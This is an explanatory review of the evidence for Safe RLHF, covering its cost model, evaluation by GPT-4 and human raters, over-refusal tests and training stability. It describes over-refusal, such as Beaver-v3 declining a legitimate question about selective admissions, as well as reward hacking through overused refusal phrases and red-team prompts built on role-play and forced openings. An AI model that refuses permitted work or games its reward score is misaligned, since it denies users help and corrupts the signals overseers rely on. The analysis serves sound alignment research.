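# How strong is the evidence for Safe RLHF? Evaluation, over-refusal and the stability of its training

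## What did the Safe RLHF experiment do, and what did it report?

Safe RLHF fine-tunes a language model to make its answers as helpful as possible while keeping their average harm below a set limit. A team at Peking University posted a preprint in October 2023 and presented the method at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the following year (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *Safe RLHF*). The team trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and tested the method on a single language model with 7 billion parameters.

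Safe RLHF modifies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human judgements about which response to a prompt is better, and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Third, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

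Most reward models are based on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers response a to response b as σ(R(a) − R(b)), where R is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability is one half when the rewards are equal and rises as a's reward increases relative to b's.

### One label for two qualities

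Asking annotators which of two responses is better assumes that "better" means one thing. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for help in becoming a serial killer. Response A refuses and says that the assistant gives no advice on illegal activities. Response B starts to explain, recommending careful planning, patience and a strong mental state. B answers the question more completely, but A is clearly preferable on harm. An annotator who can give only one overall verdict has to decide how much weight the refusal deserves, and the next annotator may weigh it differently. The reward model therefore learns a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness whose balance nobody chose.

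Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had already measured this conflict in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and for harm, and found that a preference model trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other. A single model trained on a mixture of both datasets learned to favour help where it was appropriate and polite refusal where it was not. One score can therefore represent both qualities, given suitable data. The Peking University team instead kept two scores and combined them only in the last stage of training.

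### From labels to a reward model and a cost model

The labelling scheme comes from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset from the same group. Annotators first check a question and its answer, as a pair, against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, financial crime, privacy violation, self-harm and misinformation about laws and safety. They label the pair "safe" only if it poses no risk in any category. They then rank several responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the paper's example of a user asking how to make methamphetamine, accurate step-by-step instructions rank high on helpfulness but count as extremely harmful. The harmlessness ranking must place every safe response above every harmful one.

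The Safe RLHF team worked with 70 annotators from a local firm, chosen from about 200 candidates. Each had to match the researchers' answer key at least 90% of the time before starting.

Safe RLHF used the helpfulness rankings to train an ordinary reward model. The harm rankings were not enough on their own, because a limit on harm needs a line between acceptable and unacceptable responses. A model trained only on comparisons can rank two responses by harm, but its scores have no meaningful zero to serve as that line, since adding 5 to every score leaves the differences and the predicted preferences unchanged.

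Dai and colleagues therefore built a cost model with a longer loss function (the quantity that training drives down). For a pair in which annotators ranked response a as more harmful than response b, the loss is

−log σ(C(a) − C(b)) − log σ(s(a) · C(a)) − log σ(s(b) · C(b))

where C is the cost and s is +1 for a response with a harmful label and −1 for one with a safe label. The opening term is the usual pairwise comparison, and it shrinks as the cost of a rises above the cost of b. The terms with s add classification: they push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it. A harmful response with a cost of 2 adds about 0.13 to the loss, while the same response with a cost of −2 adds about 2.13. Dai and colleagues point out that the added terms are Bradley–Terry comparisons too, against an imaginary response that lies exactly on the border and costs zero.

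The team also trained a version of the cost model without the classification terms. On test data, it correctly predicted 69.5% of the harm rankings and 55.4% of the safety labels. The full cost model from the first round correctly predicted 74.47% of the rankings and 95.62% of the labels.

### The ideal objective and the one used in training

Write x for a prompt and y for a response. The objective that Dai and colleagues started from is:

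maximise the average of R(y, x), subject to C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y.

Under this condition no response at all may cross the line. Reinforcement learning offers no easy way to guarantee that over everything a model might write, so the team trained on a weaker condition:

maximise the average of R(y, x), subject to the average of C(y, x) ≤ −d.

The team set the cost threshold, −d, to 0 in the first round and to −3 in the second and third. In their conference slides, *Safe RLHF* (2024), they describe d as a way to overshoot the constraint, because requiring the average cost to be well below zero should leave fewer individual responses with costs above zero.

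A model can meet the training limit on average cost and still produce harmful responses. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two responses, one with a cost of −10 and one with a cost of +5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a threshold of zero, although the second response is unsafe. A threshold of −3 would rule out this pair but still admit a pair at −11 and +5. The paper calls this effect "safety compensation", since very safe responses make up for unsafe ones. The number of harmful responses a model produces therefore has to be measured separately.

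To train under the limit, the team used a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which sets the weight given to harm. Training maximises reward minus λ times cost. λ rises when average cost exceeds the threshold, which shifts training towards safety, and falls when average cost is below it, which gives helpfulness more weight. Two other terms limit how much the language model changes. One penalises drift from the model that entered the round, and the other continues training on the original instruction data.

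### Three rounds, from Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3

The experiment started with Alpaca-7B, which the team reproduced by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on the open Alpaca dataset of 52,000 instruction examples. They said they chose this model because it was small enough for them to run the whole pipeline, and because it produced both harmless and harmful answers to the same prompts, which made any improvement easier to see.

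In each round, the team assembled a set of prompts, had the current model write three to six responses to each, and sent these to annotators. The team then trained a new reward model and a new cost model on the labels, and fine-tuned the language model against both. The first round produced Beaver-v1. The second started from that model and produced Beaver-v2, and the third started from Beaver-v2 and produced Beaver-v3.

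The first round used 5,318 prompts, including 3,491 safety-related ones that the team classed as unsolved. By the third round, the number of unsolved prompts had fallen to 942. To keep the prompts difficult, the researchers red-teamed the latest model before rounds two and three, writing prompts designed to draw harmful answers out of it. This added 464 prompts to the second round and 636 to the third.

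Some attacks used role-play, and others asked for the advantages of something harmful or specified how the answer had to begin. Some responses were only partial refusals. When a researcher asked for the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 declined to answer, then discussed small knives and semi-automatic guns, and then declined again. Beaver-v3 refused the same prompt without naming a weapon.

The share of labelled pairs in which both responses were unsafe fell from 44% in round one (13,687 of 31,335) to 6% in round three (1,973 of 33,300). The mix of prompts also changed, so this drop is not a clean measure of progress.

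Labelling and quality control took about three weeks per round, and training took 10 to 20 hours on a server with eight graphics processors. Dai and colleagues put the total cost at around $70,000 for annotation and $120,000 for training equipment.

### The reported results

The team found no existing test set that covered both helpfulness and harmlessness, so they built their own. It combined prompts written for the 14 harm categories, prompts from open datasets that they had kept out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. Annotators labelled each model's responses as safe or harmful. By their labels, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% for Beaver-v3.

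For a comparison on both qualities, human evaluators and GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, judged pairs of responses from different models. The team converted the wins and losses into Elo scores, the kind of rating that chess players have. The gains of Beaver-v3 over Alpaca-7B were:

| Quality | Judged by GPT-4 | Judged by humans |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +244.91 | +363.86 |
| Harmlessness | +268.31 | +237.98 |

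A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so the human ratings correspond to odds of roughly eight to one in favour of Beaver-v3 on helpfulness and roughly four to one on harmlessness.

These results date from 2023 and come from a small model of that period. Dai and colleagues noted that Llama 2 had already succeeded the LLaMA generation they used, and that their method handled only single-turn conversations, with one question and one answer. The group's later dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2025), has 19 harm categories and three levels of severity, and includes both separate and single preference labels. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to models that handle images as well as text. Outside the group, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the constrained objective while a finished model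 writes its answers, with no retraining.

### Three claims

Dai and colleagues organised their experiments around three questions, and a reader could accept their answer to one while doubting the other two.

The broadest claim is that the model became both more helpful and less harmful. The evidence is the Elo scores and the fall in harmful responses. These compare the model before and after the whole procedure, which included new labels, red-teaming and three rounds of fresh data, so they cannot show which part caused the improvement.

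A narrower claim is that separate labels for helpfulness and safety helped. Annotators agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. Their agreement with the researchers also fell, from at least 90% with separate labels to below 80% with the single label. The team then trained a model by conventional RLHF on single labels for the first-round responses. It became clearly more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than the Safe RLHF model's. Ji and colleagues had reported a similar contrast, with GPT-4 as judge. Their Safe RLHF model beat Alpaca-7B on helpfulness in 85.57% of comparisons and on harmlessness in 82.57%, while a model trained on mixed labels did so in 65.07% and 68.64%. The agreement rates are direct evidence about the labels, but the comparisons between trained models are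 harder to interpret because the Safe RLHF models differed from the others in both their labels and their use of an adaptive λ.

The remaining claim is that adapting the weight λ during training works better than fixing it. The team compared Safe RLHF with seven versions that subtracted cost from reward at a constant ratio, from 0.01 to 100, and reported that none matched it on helpfulness and harmlessness together. All the versions compared used separate scores for reward and cost, so the comparison tests the weighting and not the labelling.

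## Can the measurements of helpfulness and harmlessness be trusted?

The team measured progress with GPT-4, human annotators and two scoring models of its own. By all of these measures, Beaver-v3 was more helpful and less harmful than Alpaca-7B. However, the team trained the scoring models on the annotators' labels, so their scores do not independently confirm the annotators' findings.

### The unified models

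The three rounds' reward and cost models score on different scales. To compare the rounds, the team trained a unified reward model and a unified cost model on a balanced sample of labels from all three. The unified cost model scored about half of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts as safe. The first two rounds lowered the responses' cost scores. The third raised their reward scores while keeping most responses within the range scored as safe.

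On test data, the unified reward model matched 73.95% of the annotators' helpfulness rankings. The unified cost model matched 70.44% of their harm rankings and 85.83% of their safety labels. Dai and colleagues write that they typically consider accuracy above 75% acceptable, so both ranking figures fall short.

Models with these error rates can detect a large change in harm, but they cannot accurately measure the small amount that remains. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 responses, of which 2.45% are harmful (the rate that annotators found for Beaver-v3), and the cost model errs equally often on safe and harmful responses. It would correctly flag about 21 harmful responses and wrongly flag about 138 safe ones, giving an estimated harmful share of about 16%.

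The unified models may also share errors with the models used in training, because both learned from the same labels. If annotators tended to overrate a certain style of answer, training would push the Beaver models towards that style, and they would score higher in the evaluation for using it. The team also scored only one response per prompt, generated by choosing the most probable word at each step. Users normally get responses generated with some randomness, which can include harmful ones that this procedure misses.

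Later work gives some support for measuring safety with a cost model. *PKU-SafeRLHF* collected answers from several language models, including some unlike those in the training data, and asked people to grade their safety. The cost model's scores correlated with the human grades, and a cost of zero matched the boundary between safe and unsafe grades. That cost model was trained on a newer, larger dataset, so the result supports the approach more than it supports the 2023 models.

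### GPT-4 as a judge

The Elo gains are easier to compare as win rates. A gap of D points implies that the higher-rated model wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). The reported gains therefore give these expected win rates for Beaver-v3 over Alpaca-7B:

| Quality | Judged by GPT-4 | Judged by humans |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80.4% | 89.0% |
| Harmlessness | 82.4% | 79.7% |

Dai and colleagues call the GPT-4 and human evaluations "almost consistent". That is fair for harmlessness, where the win rates differ by less than three percentage points. On helpfulness, however, Alpaca-7B would win about one comparison in five based on GPT-4's ratings, but only one in nine based on people's. GPT-4's ratings also showed a slightly larger gain in harmlessness than in helpfulness, while in the human ratings the gain in helpfulness was much larger, exceeding the gain in harmlessness by 126 Elo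 points.

Similar averages do not show that the judges agreed about individual responses. Two judges who each prefer Beaver-v3 in 80% of comparisons could agree on anywhere from 60% to 100% of them. The paper reports no prompt-by-prompt agreement between GPT-4 and the human evaluators. It instead cites a 2023 paper by Chiang and Lee to support the claim that GPT-4 can stand in for people.

The prompt GPT-4 used to score harmlessness also rewards helpfulness, although the method is meant to separate the two. The prompt lists the 14 categories of harm and sets a scale from 0 to 10. But a response also gets a higher score for following the user's instructions, and once it meets the safety criteria, "it has to try to bring more helpful information". If two responses are equally safe, the more informative one should therefore score higher on harmlessness. Some of the 268-point gain in harmlessness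 may come from better answers rather than safer ones, and the published scores don't show how much.

The helpfulness prompt has the opposite weakness. It lists nine qualities, including accuracy, depth, politeness and the use of reliable sources, but does not tell GPT-4 to set harm aside. The human annotators had guidelines explaining how to rank helpfulness and harmlessness independently. GPT-4 might mark down a complete answer to a dangerous question as unprofessional, which would count a difference in safety as a difference in helpfulness.

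Both prompts tell GPT-4 to ignore the length and order of the responses, but it may not follow these instructions. A simple check for order effects is to swap the two responses and see whether the verdict changes, but the paper reports no such test. GPT-4's reliability matters even more because it was the only judge in the comparison with fixed weighting, according to the preprint by Dai and colleagues.

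More recent tests show how far automatic judges of safety can differ from human labels. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, the group tried several judges on its own dataset. Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to flag unsafe conversations, caught 59% of the unsafe answers, and its successor Llama Guard 2 caught 87%. In *Safe RLHF-V*, which used images and text together, a later version of Llama Guard wrongly flagged 71% of the safe examples. Some of these mismatches may reflect different definitions of harm, since the labels were the group's own. Neither test covered GPT-4 with the Safe RLHF prompts, but both are reasons to check a judge against human labels on the task at hand.

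### The human raters

The other measures have to be checked against human judgement, which was fairly noisy. Annotators agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness, 66.53% on safety and 61.65% with a single label, but these figures are not corrected for agreement by chance. If raters choose between two options and use each equally often, guessing produces 50% agreement. On that assumption, the annotators covered 38% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement on helpfulness, 33% on safety and 23% with the single label. Agreement was still higher with separate labels, but raters often disagreed even then. The paper does not report how many items the figures cover, so the uncertainty around the differences is unknown.

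The agreement figures are also hard to reconcile with the team's quality control. The researchers checked at least 10% of each batch of labels and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the sample. Two annotators who each match the researchers on 90% of the same items should agree with each other on at least 80% of them, but the reported rates are well below that. The two statistics must therefore describe different items, kinds of label or stages of checking, and Dai and colleagues do not explain which.

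Random disagreement is unlikely to have created the reported gains. Careless choices by raters would pull the win rate towards 50% and make a real improvement look smaller. Comparing Alpaca-7B with Beaver-v3 is also easier than ranking several responses from one model, as the annotators did to produce the training data.

Bias shared by the raters is a greater concern, because averaging over more people does not remove it. The team selected annotators for agreement with its own answer key, and those annotators both labeled the training data and made the final judgments about which responses were harmful. The fall in harmful responses therefore shows that the model learned to meet this team's standard of safety. Outside raters working from their own guidelines would have provided a stronger test.

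### The evaluation prompts and the missing error bars

The choice of prompts affects the results as much as the choice of judge. At least two of the three sources of evaluation prompts, the harm categories and the red-teaming, concentrate on harmful requests. The helpfulness scores may therefore mainly reflect how well a model handles sensitive questions, rather than how useful it is for ordinary work. The evaluation set also included no dedicated test of over-refusal.

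The red-teaming prompts also favour the last model, Beaver-v3, because researchers wrote them to break Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v2. The paper describes no equivalent attack on Beaver-v3 after its training ended. People looking for new weaknesses in Beaver-v3 would probably have found a higher rate of harmful responses than the reported 2.45%. The paper states that the team kept the open-dataset prompts out of training, but does not say whether it did the same with the red-teaming prompts.

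The paper gives neither the number of evaluation prompts nor the number of people who judged each comparison. The 70 annotators worked on the labelling project as a whole and may not all have taken part in the evaluation. The paper also gives no error bars for the Elo scores or the rates of harmful responses.

The fall from 53% to 2.45% is too large to be explained by chance, even if annotators labelled only 200 responses from Beaver-v3. With that sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 2.45% rate would run from about 1% to 6%. With 1,000 responses, it would run from about 1.7% to 3.6%. Smaller differences, such as those between successive Beaver models or between GPT-4 and the human evaluators, are harder to interpret without the sample size.

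Error bars of this kind would cover only the choice of prompts. Reinforcement learning also involves randomness, so two runs with the same data and settings can produce models of different quality. Dai and colleagues report no repeat runs, so each Beaver model comes from a single run. Repeating the whole procedure would have meant paying for new labels, because the later rounds used responses from the models trained in the earlier ones. But they could have repeated the first round with its existing labels in only another 10 to 20 hours of training per run.

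Other researchers can fill some of these gaps. The conference version describes a supplementary archive containing the code, preference data, evaluation prompts and the data behind the Elo scores. Anyone can use these to count the prompts and calculate confidence intervals. The preprint announced the release of the training data and code but has no such guide to the evaluation files.

Larger samples would still measure only how the model behaves when tested. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper, Davies and colleagues argued that a model can perform badly after release even if every reward in training was correct, because real use differs from training and the model may have learned a goal that only happened to coincide with the intended one. They also warned that people can be misled by the outputs they evaluate. Their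 survey appeared about three months before the Safe RLHF preprint, so it does not assess that method. On this view, good answers on an evaluation set are evidence of how the model behaves on similar prompts, but much weaker evidence that it has acquired the values its developers intended.

### Choosing which version to test

During training, developers save copies of a language model, called checkpoints. In an appendix that the preprint lacks, Dai and colleagues say they first compared checkpoints from the same training run, using the unified models and a human evaluation on a small test set. Only those that seemed good enough went on to the full evaluation by GPT-4 and people.

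The purpose was to avoid overoptimisation. The reward and cost models predict human judgement well only for responses similar to those they were trained on. If training continues too long, the language model can find responses that score well without being good, so the team looked for a point when the model had trained enough but had not started to produce such responses.

This is a reasonable way to choose a model, but it can inflate the results. If five checkpoints would each beat Alpaca-7B in exactly 70% of comparisons, the best of them on a test of 50 prompts would, by chance, appear to win about 77% on average. A final test on new prompts would remove this advantage. The appendix contrasts the "small test set" with the "entire test set", which suggests that the first was part of the second. If so, some of the luck that got a checkpoint chosen would also raise its final score. The unified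 models raise a similar problem, because the team used them both to select checkpoints and to report progress.

Dai and colleagues reply that they applied the same selection to every method, including conventional RLHF, fixed weighting and versions that tested parts of the design. They argue that this made the comparisons fairer by reducing randomness and ensuring that each algorithm was working properly. This is a good answer for comparisons between trained models if each method had a similar number of checkpoints to choose from, but the paper does not report those numbers. It does not settle the comparison with Alpaca-7B, because that model was the fixed starting point and had no set of checkpoints to choose from.

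This kind of selection is unlikely to explain gains as large as those reported. It matters more for close comparisons, where a few points could change how the methods rank.

### One base model, and later tests on others

All the 2023 experiments started from Alpaca-7B. Annotation and equipment cost roughly $190,000, which helps explain why the team did not repeat the three rounds on another model. More than half of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts were harmful, which left a lot of room for improvement. The experiments could not show how much Safe RLHF would add to a model that had already had safety training.

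The group later tried other starting points. For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, it fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion on the Alpaca instruction data, and ran experiments on these alongside the original Alpaca. It applied Safe RLHF with separate labels from the older BeaverTails dataset and from the new one, and conventional RLHF with single labels from the new one. The table shows how often each trained model beat its own starting point:

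| Starting model | Quality | Safe RLHF, BeaverTails | Conventional RLHF, new data | Safe RLHF, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-1 | Helpfulness | 76.8% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| Alpaca-1 | Harmlessness | 83.7% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca-2 (Llama 2) | Helpfulness | 78.7% | 84.3% | 87.4% |
| Alpaca-2 (Llama 2) | Harmlessness | 63.8% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca-3 (Llama 3) | Helpfulness | 74.9% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
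| Alpaca-3 (Llama 3) | Harmlessness | 77.1% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Safe RLHF improved both helpfulness and harmlessness on every starting model, which is good evidence that the 2023 result was not limited to Alpaca-7B. The table also weakens the case that the method itself produced most of the improvement. Conventional RLHF with single labels improved both qualities too, and on Alpaca-1 it came within half a point of Safe RLHF on harmlessness. Safe RLHF led by 3 to 6 points in the other five comparisons between the two methods. Changing the dataset often made a larger difference. On Alpaca-2, Safe RLHF won 63.8% of harmlessness comparisons with the BeaverTails labels and 94.0% with the new labels.

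For *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji and colleagues trained three image-and-text models, LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters, and compared each with its starting point on five evaluation sets. On every set, each trained model won more than half of the comparisons on both helpfulness and safety. The win rates ranged from 53.4% for the safety of LLaVA-1.6 on one set to 87.3% for the helpfulness of Qwen2-VL on another.

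Adding images required changes to the method. Annotators focused on different parts of an image and disagreed about whether an answer was safe, so the team replaced the safe-or-unsafe label with graded levels of harm. They also had to cap the Lagrange multiplier to stabilize training. GPT-4o was the only judge, so these results depend on a language model's judgments even more than the original ones did.

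The group that developed Safe RLHF ran both sets of later experiments, which trained only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The experiments show that the gains carry over to other models of similar size, including newer ones. They did not test whether the gains carry over to much larger models or to models that have already had extensive safety training.

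## Did the model become safer by refusing too much?

A language model can lower its rate of harmful responses by declining more requests, including harmless ones. Dai and colleagues note that a refusal can be safe but unhelpful, and they aim for a model that is "helpful, safe, and willing to respond". The SACPO paper, which presents a rival training method, later raised the concern that Safe RLHF produces exaggerated safety.

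### Why a refusal earns a low cost

A refusal such as "I cannot help with that" poses no risk in any of the 14 harm categories, even when the question was harmless, so the cost model learns to give refusals negative costs. Only the reward model penalizes unnecessary refusals.

Suppose a user asks how to kill a Python process, meaning stop a running program. A refusal has a reward of −1 and a cost of −8, while a correct answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of −3. Training maximises reward minus λ times cost. With λ at 0.5, the refusal scores 3 and the answer 3.5. With λ at 1, the refusal scores 7 and the answer 5. Both responses are safe, but a high λ favours the refusal because the objective keeps rising as cost falls further below zero. The adaptive λ falls once the average cost is below the threshold, which offers some protection.

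The team tested the model largely on risky prompts. Refusing is often the right response to such prompts, so the test cannot show whether the model refuses too much. A model that refused everything would have a harmful-response rate close to zero.

Most training prompts in each round were also safety-related, at 73% in the first (3,870 of 5,318), 70% in the second (3,413 of 4,893) and 73% in the third (4,049 of 5,550). The team used each round's prompts both to collect labels and to run the reinforcement learning. Each round included about 1,500 prompts unrelated to safety, and the model continued to train on Alpaca's ordinary instructions. However, the team cut the weight on that instruction data from 8 in the first round to 2 in the second and 1 in the third.

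### Refusals of harmless prompts

The paper's appendix gives five examples of attacks that worked on an earlier Beaver model, and Beaver-v3 refuses in all five. In one, a researcher asked for the advantages of restricting access to education. Beaver-v2 replied that selective admission can maintain standards, direct resources to those who need them and reduce overcrowding. Beaver-v3 declined because restricting education "goes against every principle of equitable and quality education". Dai and colleagues present this as an improvement, but many universities select their students, and someone preparing for a debate could reasonably ask the question. The example shows that the team's idea of harm could include a legitimate policy argument, though we can't tell from one example how often Beaver-v3 refuses.

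Testing whether a model became safer by refusing too much requires separate scores for harmless and harmful prompts. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) scores them separately because indiscriminate refusal can lower harmfulness. Among the models compared in *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), Qwen2-VL had the highest refusal rate on harmless prompts and also the highest on harmful prompts, at 90.85%.

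A standard test is *XSTest* (2023), which has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous and 200 unsafe ones. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, ran a released Beaver model on the safe prompts and on OKTest, their own set of 300 harmless questions containing words such as "kill". They tested each model with and without a system prompt, a standing instruction, that stressed safety. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each model refused, fully or partly:

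| Model | XSTest, no system prompt | XSTest, safety prompt | OKTest, no system prompt | OKTest, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 6.8% | 18.4% | 6.7% | 13.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 4.0% | 18.8% | 11.7% | 14.3% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 38.0% | 54.4% | 22.3% | 45.7% |

Beaver refused far fewer harmless prompts than Llama 2-Chat, Meta's safety-trained chat model. Its refusal rates were close to those of Vicuna, a chat model trained without RLHF. On XSTest without a system prompt, Beaver and Vicuna differed by seven prompts out of 250. GPT-4 was in the same range in the original *XSTest* study, where it fully refused 6.4% of the harmless prompts and partially refused 2%.

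This is the best direct evidence on whether Beaver refuses too much, and it counts against severe over-refusal. However, Shi and colleagues do not say which training round their Beaver model came from, so the result may not apply to Beaver-v3. They also did not test Alpaca-7B, so we cannot tell from their figures how much Safe RLHF changed the refusal rate.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) provides a second, less clear measurement. People reviewed a Safe RLHF model's responses to XSTest, and the paper lists "correct non-refusal" for 221 of the 250 safe prompts, leaving 29 failures (11.6%). However, the scoring formula counts responses judged safe, so the figure may not measure refusals alone.

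The rise in rated helpfulness also makes it unlikely that Beaver-v3 refused most requests. Human raters put it about 364 Elo points above Alpaca-7B on helpfulness. Still, raters can find some refusals helpful. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, for example, Beaver-v3 declined to answer but suggested contacting a crisis centre. Many of the evaluation prompts were risky, so the gain could partly reflect more informative refusals.

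### Errors in the cost model

A cost model that mistook safe answers for harmful ones would make the language model less likely to give those safe answers. The unified cost model's 85.83% accuracy on safety labels does not show how often it made this particular mistake.

The mix of labels makes overall accuracy harder to interpret. The cost models' accuracy on safety labels was 95.62% in the first round, 84.54% in the second and 85.88% in the third. By the third round, 88.5% of the responses in the labelled pairs were safe, counting a response once for each pair it appeared in. If the test data had the same mix, a model that labelled every response safe would have been more accurate than the third cost model. Separate error rates for safe and harmful responses would avoid this problem, but the paper does not give them.

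Dai and colleagues have better evidence for the design of the cost model. When they removed its classification terms, it predicted safety labels little better than chance. When they instead used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, the language model's harmlessness improved much less. They conclude that the rankings guide training toward less harmful responses, while the labels set the threshold between safe and unsafe.

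Pandit and colleagues argue that the rankings can outweigh the labels. When annotators compare two safe responses, they must rank one as more harmful, and the ranking term pushes its cost up. Pandit and colleagues count one label term per response but one ranking term per pair, so five responses give five label terms and ten ranking terms. In their toy example, the safer response has a fixed cost of −0.9. With that two-to-one ratio, the loss is lowest when the other response has a cost of about +0.1, which marks a safe response as unsafe.

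Safe RLHF's loss does not have this imbalance. It adds a label term for both responses in every pair, so each comparison involving a response comes with a label term for it. If C is the cost of the second response, the relevant part of the loss is

−log σ(C + 0.9) − log σ(−C)

and its lowest point is at C = −0.45, on the safe side. Repeating the comparison multiplies both terms equally and leaves that point unchanged. Adding more safe responses with negative costs does not alter the conclusion either. At a cost of zero or above, each label term pushes a safe response down harder than the matching comparison pushes it up. The toy example therefore fails as a criticism of the published loss. A trained network can still misjudge individual answers, because it has to apply what it learned to new text.

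Pandit and colleagues also report a test of the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF data. It flagged all 534 unsafe responses, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its overall accuracy was 57.8%, far below anything Dai and colleagues reported for the full cost model. In another test, it rated only 94 of 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model as safe, although human reviewers confirmed that at least 714 of the 1,000 were safe.

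These results are hard to reconcile with those of Peng and colleagues, who ran the released first-round cost model on the first-round language model's responses to a different set of prompts and found that it scored 90.58% of them as safe. The cut-off between safe and unsafe may explain part of the difference. Pandit and colleagues show Safe RLHF scores between 0 and 1, but the original costs lie on both sides of zero, so an error in converting them could make nearly everything look unsafe. Until someone repeats their test with the original scale, it is weak evidence that the cost model rejects most safe answers.

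### Do keywords drive the score?

Pandit and colleagues also argue that the cost model reacts to alarming words rather than to meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock during a jailbreak. The response says this is not realistic without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The Safe RLHF cost model scored this response 0.80, which Pandit and colleagues count as unsafe. It gave 0.70 to a response that refused to explain social engineering and called the practice dangerous and unethical.

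The second example complicates the link to over-refusal, because a cost model that penalised such words would also penalise refusals that name the danger. It might favour vague refusals over ones that give a reason.

A handful of chosen examples also cannot separate the effect of keywords from other causes. A stronger test would replace single words while keeping the meaning the same. In a similar analysis of Llama 2-Chat and Vicuna, Shi and colleagues found that a word such as "kill" had much the same influence on the model's safety judgement whether the whole question was safe or unsafe. They suggest that reward models may take similar shortcuts, but they did not test this or run the analysis on Beaver.

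### A new cost model and a fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues propose two changes. They replace the cost model with a classifier, which they built by fine-tuning Llama 2-Chat on 2,500 prompt–response pairs labelled safe or unsafe. The set deliberately includes safe responses with alarming words. They also replace the adaptive λ with a fixed penalty, so that training maximises

average reward − λ · max(average cost − limit, 0)

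with λ set to 20. The penalty disappears once the average cost is within the limit, and the objective then gives no credit for making safe responses even safer. In principle, this removes one incentive for unnecessary refusals.

The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem. If no reward exceeds R in absolute value and the penalty weight λ is at least R/ε, the best solution exceeds the cost limit by at most ε. The guarantee covers only the average cost as scored by the cost model. Individual responses can still exceed the limit, and a response that the cost model misjudges can still be harmful. Raising λ can also make the model less helpful. With λ at 30, every response in the test was scored as safe, but training also suppressed useful answers near the safety boundary.

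To separate the two changes, the team trained models with each combination and tested them on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public test of resistance to attack. Human reviewers judged the responses:

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive λ | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New classifier | Adaptive λ | 71.0% | 64.5% |
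| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% |

Each change helped on its own, and the two together helped most. WildGuard, an external safety classifier, ranked the four models in the same order. The gain was smaller when people compared the new model directly with Safe RLHF. Over 1,172 prompts, the new model's win rate was 54.4% on helpfulness and 59.5% on harmlessness, counting ties as half a win.

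The results are more informative about resistance to attack than about over-refusal. On the safe XSTest prompts, reviewers judged 225 of the new model's 250 responses correct, only four more than for the Safe RLHF model. If the old cost model had taught widespread refusal, replacing it should have made a larger difference. The Safe RLHF model refused too little on JailbreakBench, where 43% of its responses were unsafe.

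### Overoptimising the cost score

Even a fairly accurate cost model can mislead if training optimizes too strongly against it, and refusing is an easy way to get a low cost. If a certain refusal phrase always gets a very negative cost, training can teach the language model to use it more often, which lowers the cost without preventing any further harm.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that prolonged training against unchanged scoring models can easily end in reward hacking of this kind, so they chose checkpoints from before this happened. Collecting new labels and training new scoring models in each round also helped, because the scores reflected the kind of responses the language model had started to write. The penalty on drift gave weaker protection over the whole experiment, because it measured distance from the model that began each round, and that model changed each time.

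Peng and colleagues had the same problem. They adjusted the scales of the reward and cost terms to stop the language model from producing meaningless text that scored well.

Constraints can themselves remedy reward model overoptimization. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied training against several reward models at once. Beyond a certain point, a higher score from one model went with worse quality on their evaluation measure, and that point depended on how the reward models were correlated. They used Lagrange multipliers to keep each score within the range where it was still a useful guide to quality.

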